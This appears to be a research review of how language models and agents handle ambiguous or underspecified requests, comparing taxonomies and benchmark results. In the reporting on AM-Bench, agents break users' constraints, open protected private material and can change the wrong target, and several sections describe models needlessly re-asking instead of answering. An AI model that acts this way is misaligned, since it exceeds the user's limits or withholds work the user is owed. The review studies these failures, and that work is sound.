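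The same missing detail can also fit two definitions. Zhang, Qin and colleagues put "Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy?" in CLAMBER's "what" category because the user hasn't said which version they mean. But a film, a television series and a game share that title, so the question would fit CLAMBER's lexical category just as well. The "what" category covers whatever the others don't, so the label may depend on which categories an annotator considers first.

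Huang accepts overlapping types because the thesis uses them to help models recognise underspecified questions and doesn't need to sort each question exactly. Tang, Soulier and Guigue wanted mutually exclusive types, but their method lets a model assign several to the same query. The mirror search, for example, is labelled both "generalize" and "specify". A builder who needs one label per episode can avoid part of the problem by removing only one detail at a time, but that detail may still fit two categories.

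### How closely models match expert labels

Huang began with categories from linguistics and adjusted them while annotating real questions. Huang dropped syntactic and pragmatic ambiguity because they were rare in the sample, and merged lexical and referential ambiguity into one type. The types have plain names because models in early trials did not reliably interpret the linguistic terms correctly.

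For the 2026 study, Huang and colleagues looked for a model that could detect underspecified questions. They tested ten models on 855 questions from CLAMBER, IN3 and CoCoNot (a set of requests that a chatbot should not simply answer), and on 150 questions that a co-author with expertise in formal linguistics had reviewed by hand. Qwen3-4B did best, with an accuracy of 0.71 on the larger set and 0.77 on the expert-reviewed set. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 0.70 and 0.72.

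With an accuracy of 0.77, the model's labels differed from the expert's on about 35 of the 150 questions. The accuracy may be slightly inflated because the researchers used these same scores to choose the model. More importantly, the model only had to classify each question as underspecified or not. The expert also assigned a type to each underspecified question, but the test did not compare those types with a model's choices.

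Even the yes-or-no judgment of whether a request is underspecified depends on where each annotator draws the line. In the thesis, the human label for "the ten best rock guitarists of all time" was fully specified, while the label for "the top 10 best-rated restaurants in New York City" was underspecified. Huang suggests that people have a shared idea of the great guitarists but know of several ways to rate restaurants. One model labeled the guitarist request underspecified because it didn't define "best," and another labeled the restaurant request fully specified on the grounds that "best-rated" has a generally understood meaning. The first model also flagged "the population of Australia in 2021" for not specifying a data source or an exact date.

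Agreement also varied with the source of the labels. With the same prompt, Qwen3-4B matched 81% of the labels from CoCoNot, 73% from IN3 and 65% from CLAMBER, which covers the widest range of categories. On AmbigQA, accuracy was close to guessing, at 43% to 61% across all the models and prompts in the first part of the thesis. Huang suspects that AmbigQA's annotators were inconsistent and that searching Wikipedia for every possible answer led them to count finer distinctions than most people would.

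Some disagreement between people and models probably comes from the texts themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human annotators on various labelling tasks, though not on types of ambiguity. In the studies where people agreed with one another relatively well, the models' average agreement with a third person was about 0.89 when two people had given a text the same label, and 0.66 when those two had disagreed. A builder could therefore ask two people to label a sample of requests before concluding that a model's category is wrong.

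### What rewriting the questions did

Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to sort 3,824 questions from four standard question sets. The model classed as underspecified 15.9% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% of the questions in FRAMES, each of which combines several facts. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the dataset's answer was Manchester City.

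The researchers then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the underspecified questions. Each model answered the questions that the other had rewritten. These are the scores on F1, the measure of overlap with the correct answers:

| Question set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
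| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

F1 rose in seven of the eight comparisons. A second measure, in which a language model judged the answers, rose in all eight.

The rewriting model could see the correct answer, so Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound. They found little word overlap between the new questions and the answers, but that check would miss a hint in different words or an added fact that made the question easier. For example, one FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a composer's father. Qwen3-4B labeled it underspecified because historians dispute the cause of death, but the user's meaning is clear. A rewrite that named the disease would remove a step of the problem instead of clarifying what the user wanted.

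The experiment still supports the idea that unclear questions cause some apparent errors. It doesn't show which of the four types causes the most, because the results combine all four.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) studied whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. Ten models first answered the questions normally, and another model checked each response for a clarifying question. In a separate test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous and explained why. The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages below describe older systems.

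| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

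GPT-4o classified 80.3% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity without showing it in their responses, and they attribute this to training that rewards direct answers.

The gap is real, but the models recognize ambiguity less reliably than "knowing" suggests. GPT-4o also called 61.9% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished between clear and ambiguous questions. If both groups counted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have the highest accuracy of the ten models, at about 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The test prompt listed several ways a question can be ambiguous, which may have encouraged the models to find one. In the normal setting, their task was to answer the question.

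Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. The share of these questions that GPT-4o recognised as ambiguous also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%. Evidently, seeing a passage that supports one answer does not lead a model to look for others.

Some AmbigQA labels are also doubtful. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) re-examined the dataset in *What Is a Clarification?* and rejected some questions labelled ambiguous. One was "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?", which has two parts but only one reading. Another was "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which annotators had listed versions from different years. A model that called either question clear would have lost marks in Su and Cardie's test, perhaps unfairly.

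### Which categories models see

Su and Cardie also compared the kinds of ambiguity that people and models see. They used six named categories and an "other" category:

| Category | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which version of one work or product | "Who played Annie?" |
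| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" |
| Semantic | The meaning of the wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" |
| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" |

"Scope" here means how broad the answer should be, not the scope of quantifiers. The question about the war could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle, so it would fall under perspective or granularity in the four linguistic types.

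For each question that a model correctly classified as ambiguous, GPT-5 assigned one or more categories to the model's explanation. Su and Cardie then compared each model's distribution of categories with the human one. Almost all the models overused identity, where a name could refer to several things, and, to a lesser extent, version. They greatly underused scope, where an answer could be more or less detailed. The difference was largest for GPT-4.

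This comparison doesn't measure agreement on individual questions. If people assigned "identity" to one question and "version" to another, and a model did the reverse, the distributions would be identical even though the model disagreed with them on both questions. GPT-5 may also have made errors when it sorted the explanations.

The result still matters for builders who let a model label their training data. If the model labels granularity problems as identity problems, the builder may believe that the data covers identity well and contains few granularity questions. Checking a sample from each category by hand would reveal the mislabeling, but measuring overall accuracy on "ambiguous or clear" would not.

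### Naming the types in a prompt

Tang, Soulier and Guigue tested whether describing ambiguity categories in a prompt improves the clarifying questions a model asks. They used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and compared prompts with and without definitions of their three types, and with and without an instruction to reason before asking. The prompt with both told the model to work out which types applied and then write questions to match. All the prompts included a few worked examples.

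The score below measures how similar the model's best question was to one written by a person. Qulac and ClariQ contain web searches, and RaoCQ contains posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

| Prompt | Qulac | ClariQ | RaoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No types, no reasoning | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| Types only | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning only | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Reasoning about types | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

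Definitions alone slightly lowered the scores, but reasoning about the types gave the best results on all three datasets. The advantage was largest for the most ambiguous searches in ClariQ, where reasoning about the types scored 82.4, compared with 78.0 for free reasoning.

The practical benefit of reasoning about types was smaller. In one test, a simulated user answered the model's question and a search engine ranked documents for the clarified query. The ranking score was 0.123 without clarification, 0.232 with the simplest prompt and 0.244 with reasoning about types, so most of the improvement came from asking any question at all.

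These results don't show that the model assigned the right types. Tang, Soulier and Guigue consider its choices sensible because it chose "generalize" for 12.3% of the longer StackExchange posts and for less than 2% of the web searches, but they did not compare the choices with human labels. Reasoning about types could also raise the similarity score just by making the questions more varied, since only the best question counted.

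Huang's thesis reports a similar result for detecting underspecified questions. When prompted to reason, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.70 without any types, and 0.67 or 0.69 with only their names, depending on the prompt's wording. Full definitions didn't help either. Accuracy rose to between 0.71 and 0.73 when the prompt included 150 examples with their types and an explanation of each label. The same examples without types or explanations gave 0.66 or 0.68. The explanations may therefore have mattered more than the types. The best result was not significantly better than the 0.71 from a simple prompt.

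### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The schemes above mostly treat ambiguity as a property of the request. Tang, Tomov and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that it also depends on the model's knowledge. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Only a model that has learned both answers has to choose between them.

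They call the set of all correct answers W(x), where x is the question. M(x) is the part of that set that a particular model can reliably produce. "World ambiguity" is the number of answers in W(x), and "model ambiguity" is the number in M(x). The model should then respond as follows:

- If M(x) is empty, say that it can't answer.
- If M(x) contains one answer, give it.
- If M(x) contains two or more answers, ask which reading the user means.

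To estimate M(x), the researchers have the model list possible answers and write a more specific question for each one. The model then answers each specific question ten times, and an answer stays in the set if the model repeats it at least six times. For example, the model should write a question about the 2016 film for the answer "Scarlett Johansson", then answer that question with "Scarlett Johansson". This method had the highest F1 in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

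Under this rule, if the user means the 1967 film and the model can list only the 2016 cast, it will confidently give the wrong answer. The model may still recognise that the older film exists, in which case it could ask which film the user means and then look up the cast. Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. This omission matters more for agents with search tools, since they can look up answers they haven't memorised.

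The proposal nevertheless exposes a problem with fixed categories, because the same request with the same hidden intent can belong to different categories for different agents. In the restaurant request, an agent that can see the sender's calendar may find both a design team and a product team, so it faces an ambiguous reference and should ask which one is coming. An agent without access to the calendar knows of no particular team, so it faces missing information and would do better to ask who is coming. This example extends the proposal from facts a model remembers to facts an agent can look up, an extension the researchers did not test.

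CLAMBER's "unfamiliar" category depends on the model, because a product may be unfamiliar to one model but not to another. CLAMBER avoids this problem by using invented entities, but anyone building tasks from ordinary requests would need to record what information the agent has in each episode and recheck the labels when that information changes.

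## Which categories do models fail to ask about?

Models ask about some kinds of gap far more often than others. They may ask when the gap corresponds to a named slot, such as a unit or a date, but not when they would have to infer the gap from its consequences. For example, a programming task may not specify whether two updates happen one after the other or at the same time, even though no field in the request is empty. Results on programming problems give this explanation some support, but results on website design and everyday conversation fit it less well. Those results suggest instead that models ask when they can't produce any answer without more information, and otherwise fill the gap with a default.

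The studies measure success differently. Some record whether the model asked anything, others whether its question mentioned the right category or matched a stored question, and one also checks the final answer. A model that scores 90% in one study can therefore behave worse than one that scores 30% in another, so the ranking of categories within a study matters more than the scores themselves.

### Units and precision against ordering and ties

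*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask for details missing from programming problems. Two annotators deleted 690 details from 419 problems, one to three from each, and wrote a key question and its answer for each deleted detail. The researchers call every gap an ambiguity, but most of the gaps are missing information, because the annotators only deleted text. Terminology and output format are the most common of the benchmark's ten types of gap.

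At each turn, the model had to ask exactly one question or submit its code. GPT-4o judged whether the question matched one of the key questions. A match counted as a hit and earned the stored answer. For any other question, the model was told that nothing was ambiguous on that point. The researchers broke the results down by type for five models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. These are the easiest and hardest types they point to:

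| Type | What the key question asks | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places to print | 100% for GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, 0% for Qwen3 |
| Units | Whether the result is in seconds or minutes | 66.7% for GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, 0% for Qwen3 |
| Collection semantics | Which elements of a collection count as active | At most 16.7% for any model |
| Comparison rules | How to break a tie between equal scores | At most 12.5% for any model |
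| Ordering and atomicity | Whether updates happen one by one or all at once | 0% for GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen3 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that models do better when the missing information is an explicit, local detail than when they must infer hidden behaviour or the order of execution. However, this conclusion probably rests on very few items. A rate of 66.7% could be two hits out of three, 16.7% one out of six, and 12.5% one out of eight. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but so many simple fractions and zeros suggest that the rare types have only a few items each. If the units type has three items, one more hit would raise a model from 66.7% to 100%.

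Comparison rules also fit the slot pattern badly. A programmer sorting items by score knows that ties need a rule, and that rule is as easy to name as a unit, but no model did well on this category.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about categories, because the model asked few questions of any kind. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average, but Qwen3-235B asked 0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Qwen3's zeros on units and precision may therefore reflect a general tendency to ask few questions. Gemini asked 2.22 questions per problem, more than necessary, and many of them did not address the key gaps.

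Some deletions also left no real gap. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and up to 100 instructions, each of which adds a card or removes the top one. The annotators deleted a sentence stating that the stack always has at least one card. A model then ignored the 100 cards and wrote a program that began with an empty stack, which caused a runtime error. A stack of 100 cards can't run out before the hundredth removal, so the shortened problem still contained the answer, and asking whether the stack could be empty would have been over-asking.

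The number of gaps had a clearer effect than their type. With one gap, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the key question 30% of the time. With two, the best model asked both key questions 8% of the time, and with three, almost no model ever asked all three. Extended reasoning did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with it (0.24 per problem), and GPT-5 asked 0.70.

### The right category and the wrong answer

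A model can ask about the right category and still fail to give the user what they wanted. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) measures these two abilities separately with 173 questions about company filings, 120 in Chinese and 53 in English. Each question has two readings that lead to different figures. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. The benchmark stores one figure as the intended answer and the other as the default, which a non-expert would supposedly assume.

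| Category | What is unclear | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entity scope | The whole company or one part of it | 94 |
| Metric definition | Standard accounting figures or adjusted ones | 63 |
| Recognition policy | Which rule decides when revenue counts | 9 |
| Temporal scope | Which period | 7 |
| Filing vintage | The original filing or a corrected one | 0 |

The model could search the filings, ask the simulated user a yes-or-no question, or answer. A single language model, GPT-4o-mini, both classified each question by the categories it mentioned and checked the final figure against the intended one. The GPT models almost always mentioned the right category in the two large groups, but they rarely reached the right figure:

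| Model | Entity: category mentioned | Entity: correct answer | Metric: category mentioned | Metric: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 23% | 92% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | At most 5% | 97% | At most 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Counting every category a question mentions is a generous standard, because one question can mention several. For example, "Do you mean Meta's consolidated operating income for 2023?" mentions the entity, the metric and the period. Under a stricter measure, which counted only the main subject of the question, the models asked about the entity or the metric at most 16% of the time. They usually asked about the period instead. If a user says no to a question that combines several categories, the model still doesn't know which part was wrong, which may explain some of the failures.

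When Wang and colleagues gave the three GPT models the intended reading and a passage containing both figures, the models answered 93% to 95% of the questions correctly, so their knowledge of finance was not the main obstacle. In 87% of GPT-4o's errors in normal use, it was still asking for details, such as the exact period, instead of answering after the user had replied.

GPT-5-mini tended to ask open-ended questions, which the simulated user couldn't answer. Even with a simulator that could answer them, it still got none right on a subset of 50 test questions. Requiring GPT-5 to ask four clarifying questions before answering lowered its overall accuracy from 20.2% to 1.5%.

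The questions are hard for people too. Two annotators with financial training, who could ask one yes-or-no question each time, reached the intended answer on 30% of a sample of 50.

No model asked about recognition policy, but the nine questions in this category are a weak test of whether models have a blind spot there. One is about General Electric's revenues, which were $67.95 billion in total, or $26.79 billion counting only revenue recognised at a single point in time. Few people who ask for a company's revenues want the second figure, so most users would find a question about it unnecessary. The human annotators never asked about recognition policy either. Wang and colleagues recommend rebuilding this category before drawing firm conclusions from it.

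Even the Meta example is debatable, since most people would probably assume the question meant the whole company. Every question in the benchmark is supposed to need clarification, so a model can't lose points for asking when the ordinary reading was good enough.

### Requests that leave room for a default

The categories in a general-purpose benchmark have larger and equal groups. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, divide ambiguity into five dimensions:

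- Linguistic ambiguity lies in the wording.
- Intent ambiguity concerns what the user wants done.
- Contextual ambiguity concerns an unclear person, thing, place or time.
- Epistemic ambiguity concerns knowledge the user wrongly assumes the model shares, unfamiliar entities, and subjective standards.
- Interactional ambiguity arises when the user's reply is itself unclear.

The first four dimensions have three subtypes each, with 85 opening queries per subtype. Luo and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each turn, they scored whether the model correctly chose between asking and answering. Every opening query was meant to be ambiguous, so the score for the first turn is just the percentage of queries on which the model asked a question. These are the results for eight of the subtypes:

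| Subtype | Example | Average of ten models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Help me write a report." | 96% | 73% and 100% |
| Knowledge gap | "You remember the new update, right?" | 95% | 69% and 100% |
| Value | "Recommend a good movie." | 83% | 59% and 99% |
| Lexical | "Please tell me about the seal." | 76% | 28% and 92% |
| Syntactic | "List movies from the 1990s starring actors from Canada." | 73% | 44% and 100% |
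| Spatial | "Tell me how to reach London." | 64% | 60% and 76% |
| Entity | "Who is the real Spider-Man?" | 60% | 4% and 78% |
| Scope | "Tell me about quantum computing." | 54% | 16% and 86% |

"Scope" here means how broad the task is, as it does in Su and Cardie's categories.

Models seem to ask for clarification when they have nothing to work with. Nobody can write a report without a topic, but a model can say something reasonable about quantum computing or list the usual ways to reach London. This explanation fits the results better than one based on named slots. Every route planner has a field for the starting point, so if named slots were what mattered, spatial queries should be among the easiest, but they rank near the bottom.

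This also explains an apparent conflict with earlier results. Models nearly always asked about unclear goals in Luo and colleagues' work, but in Sikes and Sreedharan's, they asked nothing unprompted when a planning problem omitted some of the user's goals. A request like "Help me write a report" obviously lacks something, whereas the shortened goal lists looked complete. How well models ask about goals therefore depends on which kind of goal is missing.

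Website design provides an even clearer exception to the slot pattern. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, had models interview a simulated client who wanted a website. The 101 scenarios contain 632 hidden requirements, divided fairly evenly among interaction (how users operate the site), content (what information it shows) and style (its layout and appearance). The model asked one question per turn, for up to 20 turns, and a judge recorded which hidden requirements its questions addressed. These are the results without extended reasoning:

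| Model | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 23% | Under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 19% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 13% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 12% | Under 1% |

No model did well on style, even though a question like "What colours would you like?" is about as easy as an interviewer can ask. GPT-5.2 used almost all of its 20 turns on average, so it had plenty of chances to ask. A model can always choose a layout and colour scheme without asking, which again fits the idea that models ask less when they can use a default.

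The style scores are so low that errors by the judge may partly explain them. Jin and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with experts' on 33 real interviews about a salon and a chain of ski resorts. They report good agreement overall but don't report agreement on style separately, so the judge could have often missed style questions without the comparison showing it.

When a query is missing a single detail, agents that write research reports rarely ask about it, whatever kind of detail it is. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed one kind of information at a time from queries in three benchmarks, producing 477 queries without their scope limits (such as a period or a population), 409 with technical terms replaced by generic ones, and 150 without the user's preferences for the answer. It then recorded how often each agent asked the user a question.

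An agent built on GPT-5.4 asked about at most 1.7% of the queries missing scope limits in any of the three benchmarks, and at most 2.1% of those missing preferences. It asked about 9.5% of the queries with generic terms in two benchmarks and none in the third. A generic term can hint that a detail is missing. When "a fungus" replaced the name of a species in one query, a reader could wonder which fungus the user meant, whereas a query that has lost its time limit still looks like a complete question about all periods. When the researchers removed all three kinds of information at once, the agent still asked about only 12.6% to 18.1% of the queries.

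### When the user's reply is unclear

Luo and colleagues' fifth dimension, interactional ambiguity, depends on what the user says after the first question. They extended each of the 1,020 opening queries into six dialogues, each with a different type of simulated user. After the simulated user replied, the model again had to choose whether to ask or answer.

| User's reply | Correct next step | Average of ten models |
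|---|---|---|
| Off topic | Ask again | 84% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 79% |
| Vague | Ask again | 77% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 73% |
| Precise | Answer | 66% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 44% |

Factually wrong replies were the hardest unclear replies for models to handle, perhaps because nothing in their wording signals a problem and the model has to compare them with what it knows. But the two lowest scores came from asking again when the model should have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after 95.5% of vague replies but answered after only 48.7% of precise replies and 14.5% of refusals, so part of its success on unclear replies comes from asking regardless of what the user says. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B answered after 96.6% of precise replies but asked again after only 36.5% of vague ones.

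The researchers also report that performance drops sharply on the second turn and further on the third, and *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should refrain from acting, repeats this finding in its review of earlier work. Part of the decline comes from the scoring. On average, o3 made the right choice on the second turn in 64.2% of cases, but the breakdown by subtype lists 46.1% for the same turn. That equals 64.2% multiplied by o3's first-turn score of 71.8%, and the same calculation comes within one percentage point of the reported figure for all ten models. The breakdown therefore probably counts the second turn as correct only if the model was also right on the first.

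By this measure, three models improved from the second turn to the third, with Gemini rising from 64.4% to 79.7%. Only dialogues with the four kinds of unclear reply have a third turn, so a model that keeps asking does well on that turn. The smaller models did decline. Qwen2.5-7B asked a question on 87.4% of the opening queries but was still making the right choice by the third turn in only 20.9% of dialogues.

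The differences between categories also grew. By the third turn, the ten models averaged 76% on knowledge gaps and 22% on scope. Once a user has answered a clarifying question about quantum computing, even vaguely, most models start explaining.

### Syntactic and lexical ambiguity

In Luo and colleagues' results, models on average asked about lexical and syntactic ambiguity at almost the same rate, but they differed in which kind they missed more often. On the first turn, o3 asked about 90.6% of the lexical queries and 57.6% of the syntactic ones, whereas Gemini asked about 88.2% and 100%.

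Small open models show the same inconsistency when they only have to recognise the ambiguity. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) asked four older models of about 7 billion parameters whether individual sentences were ambiguous. Its 1,097 syntactic and 224 lexical test sentences were made by changing words in eight syntactically ambiguous sentences and 16 lexically ambiguous ones. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous, but replacing "telescope" with "book" leaves only one sensible reading, because people don't use books to see. The benchmark also has 208 sentences based on words that sound alike, which matter more for speech.

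| Model | Accuracy on syntactic sentences | Accuracy on lexical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 36.0% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 | 46.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | 52.5% | 26.8% |

Two models did better on lexical sentences and two on syntactic ones. Gemma did much better on the syntactic sentences because it called almost every sentence ambiguous, and about half of the syntactic sentences are, while fewer of the lexical ones are. A model that always answered "not ambiguous" would have beaten all four models on the lexical set. The results therefore don't establish which kind of ambiguity is harder to recognise.

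The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3 and Gemma, and it separated ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 90% accuracy. They take this as evidence that the models hold information about ambiguity that their answers don't reflect. However, all 142 sentences in this test were variants of the telescope sentence, so the classifier might have learned only to distinguish things people see with, such as binoculars, from other objects.

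Even if these scores were reliable, they would not predict how often a model asks for clarification. Su and Cardie found that models can label a question ambiguous and then answer it anyway.

### Slots or defaults?

The two explanations lead to different predictions when a gap is easy to name but also easy to fill with a default. The table below compares examples from the three studies with the most relevant categories. The middle columns contain this report's judgements about the examples, not the researchers'.

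| Gap | Does it have an obvious name? | Can the model continue without asking? | How often models asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or topic of a report (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | No | 73–100% |
| Starting point of a journey (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with general directions | 60–76% |
| Breadth of an explanation (Luo and colleagues) | Not really | Yes | 16–86% |
| Decimal places (Fang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 0–100% |
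| Tie-breaking rule (Fang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | At most 12.5% |
| Order of updates (Fang and colleagues) | Not really | Yes | 0% for three of five models |
| Colours and layout (Jin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | At most 1% |

An obvious name isn't enough to make models ask about a missing detail, because they ignored colours and tie-breaking rules. Whether a default is available explains more, but decimal places are an exception, because models ask about them even though a program can print a number without being told how to round it. Perhaps this is because programming problems usually specify precision, so its absence is unusual. This might also explain why the models in *FinInteract* kept asking about the period, which a financial question normally includes.

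Wang and colleagues suggest that models overlook recognition policy because a more noticeable ambiguity is usually present. Recognition policy was the main ambiguity in 4% of the passages where it was a candidate, compared with 92% for entity scope. But temporal scope was the main ambiguity in only 15% of its candidate passages, and the models still mentioned the period in all seven temporal questions, so how often a category is the main ambiguity doesn't predict whether models will ask about it.

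A more direct test is to give the model a list of things to check. If it ignores colours because it never considers them, a list that includes appearance should help. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) gave an interviewing agent an ontology, a structured description of the kinds of requirement a project can have, and evaluated it on the categories from *ReqElicitGym*. The agent uncovered 55% of the style requirements, compared with less than 1% for ordinary prompts with or without step-by-step reasoning. It also uncovered 74% of the interaction requirements and 64% of the content requirements. Evidently, models can ask about style when directed to, and the judge can recognise such questions at least some of the time.

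A list of categories also helped with financial questions. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to mark each of their five categories as resolved or unknown, ask about the unknown ones, and answer only once all five were resolved. Accuracy on 50 questions rose from 34% to 46%, whereas requiring the model to ask a clarifying question without the list lowered it to 10%. The improvement amounts to six questions, and the instructions also controlled when the model could answer, so the list may not explain all of it.

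### Newer models

Most of these category results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, but *FinInteract* includes a smaller test of seven newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 50 questions, including 29 about entity scope and 19 about metric definition. The models' clarifying questions mentioned a correct category 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. They reached the intended answer on 21% to 48% of the entity questions and 26% to 42% of the metric questions. Most did better than GPT-5 did in the full test, but they still asked about the right category far more often than they answered correctly.

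Being able to ask improved the answers of only one of the seven newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which went from 6% correct when it could only search to 30% when it could also ask. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 46% of the time when it could only search and 44% when it could also ask. The search results contained both the intended figure and the default one, so a model that picked one at random would have been right about half the time. The sample had at most one question for each of the remaining categories, which is too few to tell whether newer models still overlook recognition policy.

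Some newer agents do ask about several gaps at once. In one run from Huang and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-Sol had to filter bank transactions without the necessary context, and it asked in a single message for the company, the output location and the output format. All three have obvious names, and at least the company had no sensible default, so the example fits both explanations.

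## Which gaps do agents handle worst when they act?

Missing constraints hurt agents' performance most in the largest comparison so far, which counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task and obeys the user's rules. Agents still finish the task when constraints are missing, but they break the rules. When the goal is unclear, they more often leave the task unfinished, and when the target is unclear, they can delete or change the wrong thing. The ranking varies between benchmarks, partly because they differ in how tasks are edited and scored.

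The largest comparison is AM-Bench, from October 2026. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs. Each task has a fully specified version and six unclear ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models (two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and carry out its tool calls. They ran every version three times with each of the 20 pairings of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

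Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it obeyed the user's constraints, and success requires both.

| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
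| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

When the goal was missing, agents obeyed the rules but didn't finish in 80.0% of runs. Stopping can be the right decision if the agent also asks what the user wants. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness obeyed the rules but didn't finish in 112 runs with a missing goal, and it asked a question in only 55 of them.

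Agents tend to guess when a goal is ambiguous. In the file task, the user asks for "a suitable summary", but the only accepted result is the number of lines, so a sensible paragraph about the contents would fail. Across all tasks with ambiguous goals, 39.7% of pairings succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only 10.8% succeeded all three times. With complete requests, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if agents sometimes chose the intended reading by chance.

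Agents used the most extra tokens when the context was unclear. In one task, the agent has to produce a sales report, and the complete request identifies the authoritative data. The ambiguous version refers only to "available task sources", while the tools also give access to archived data and data from a related source. GLM-5.3 in Codex opened distracting sources like these in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of fully specified runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these searches explain the extra tokens.

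### Why missing constraints never led to success

Removing a constraint leaves the goal, the data and the submission instructions in place, so the agent can still finish. Agents completed slightly more tasks with missing constraints than with complete requests, but every completed run broke at least one rule.

In one task, the agent must find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. Under the complete request, the agent may not open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions include warnings that this material is private and not needed. The version with missing constraints omits the prohibition and the warnings, and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction can fail the task even if its invitation is perfect.

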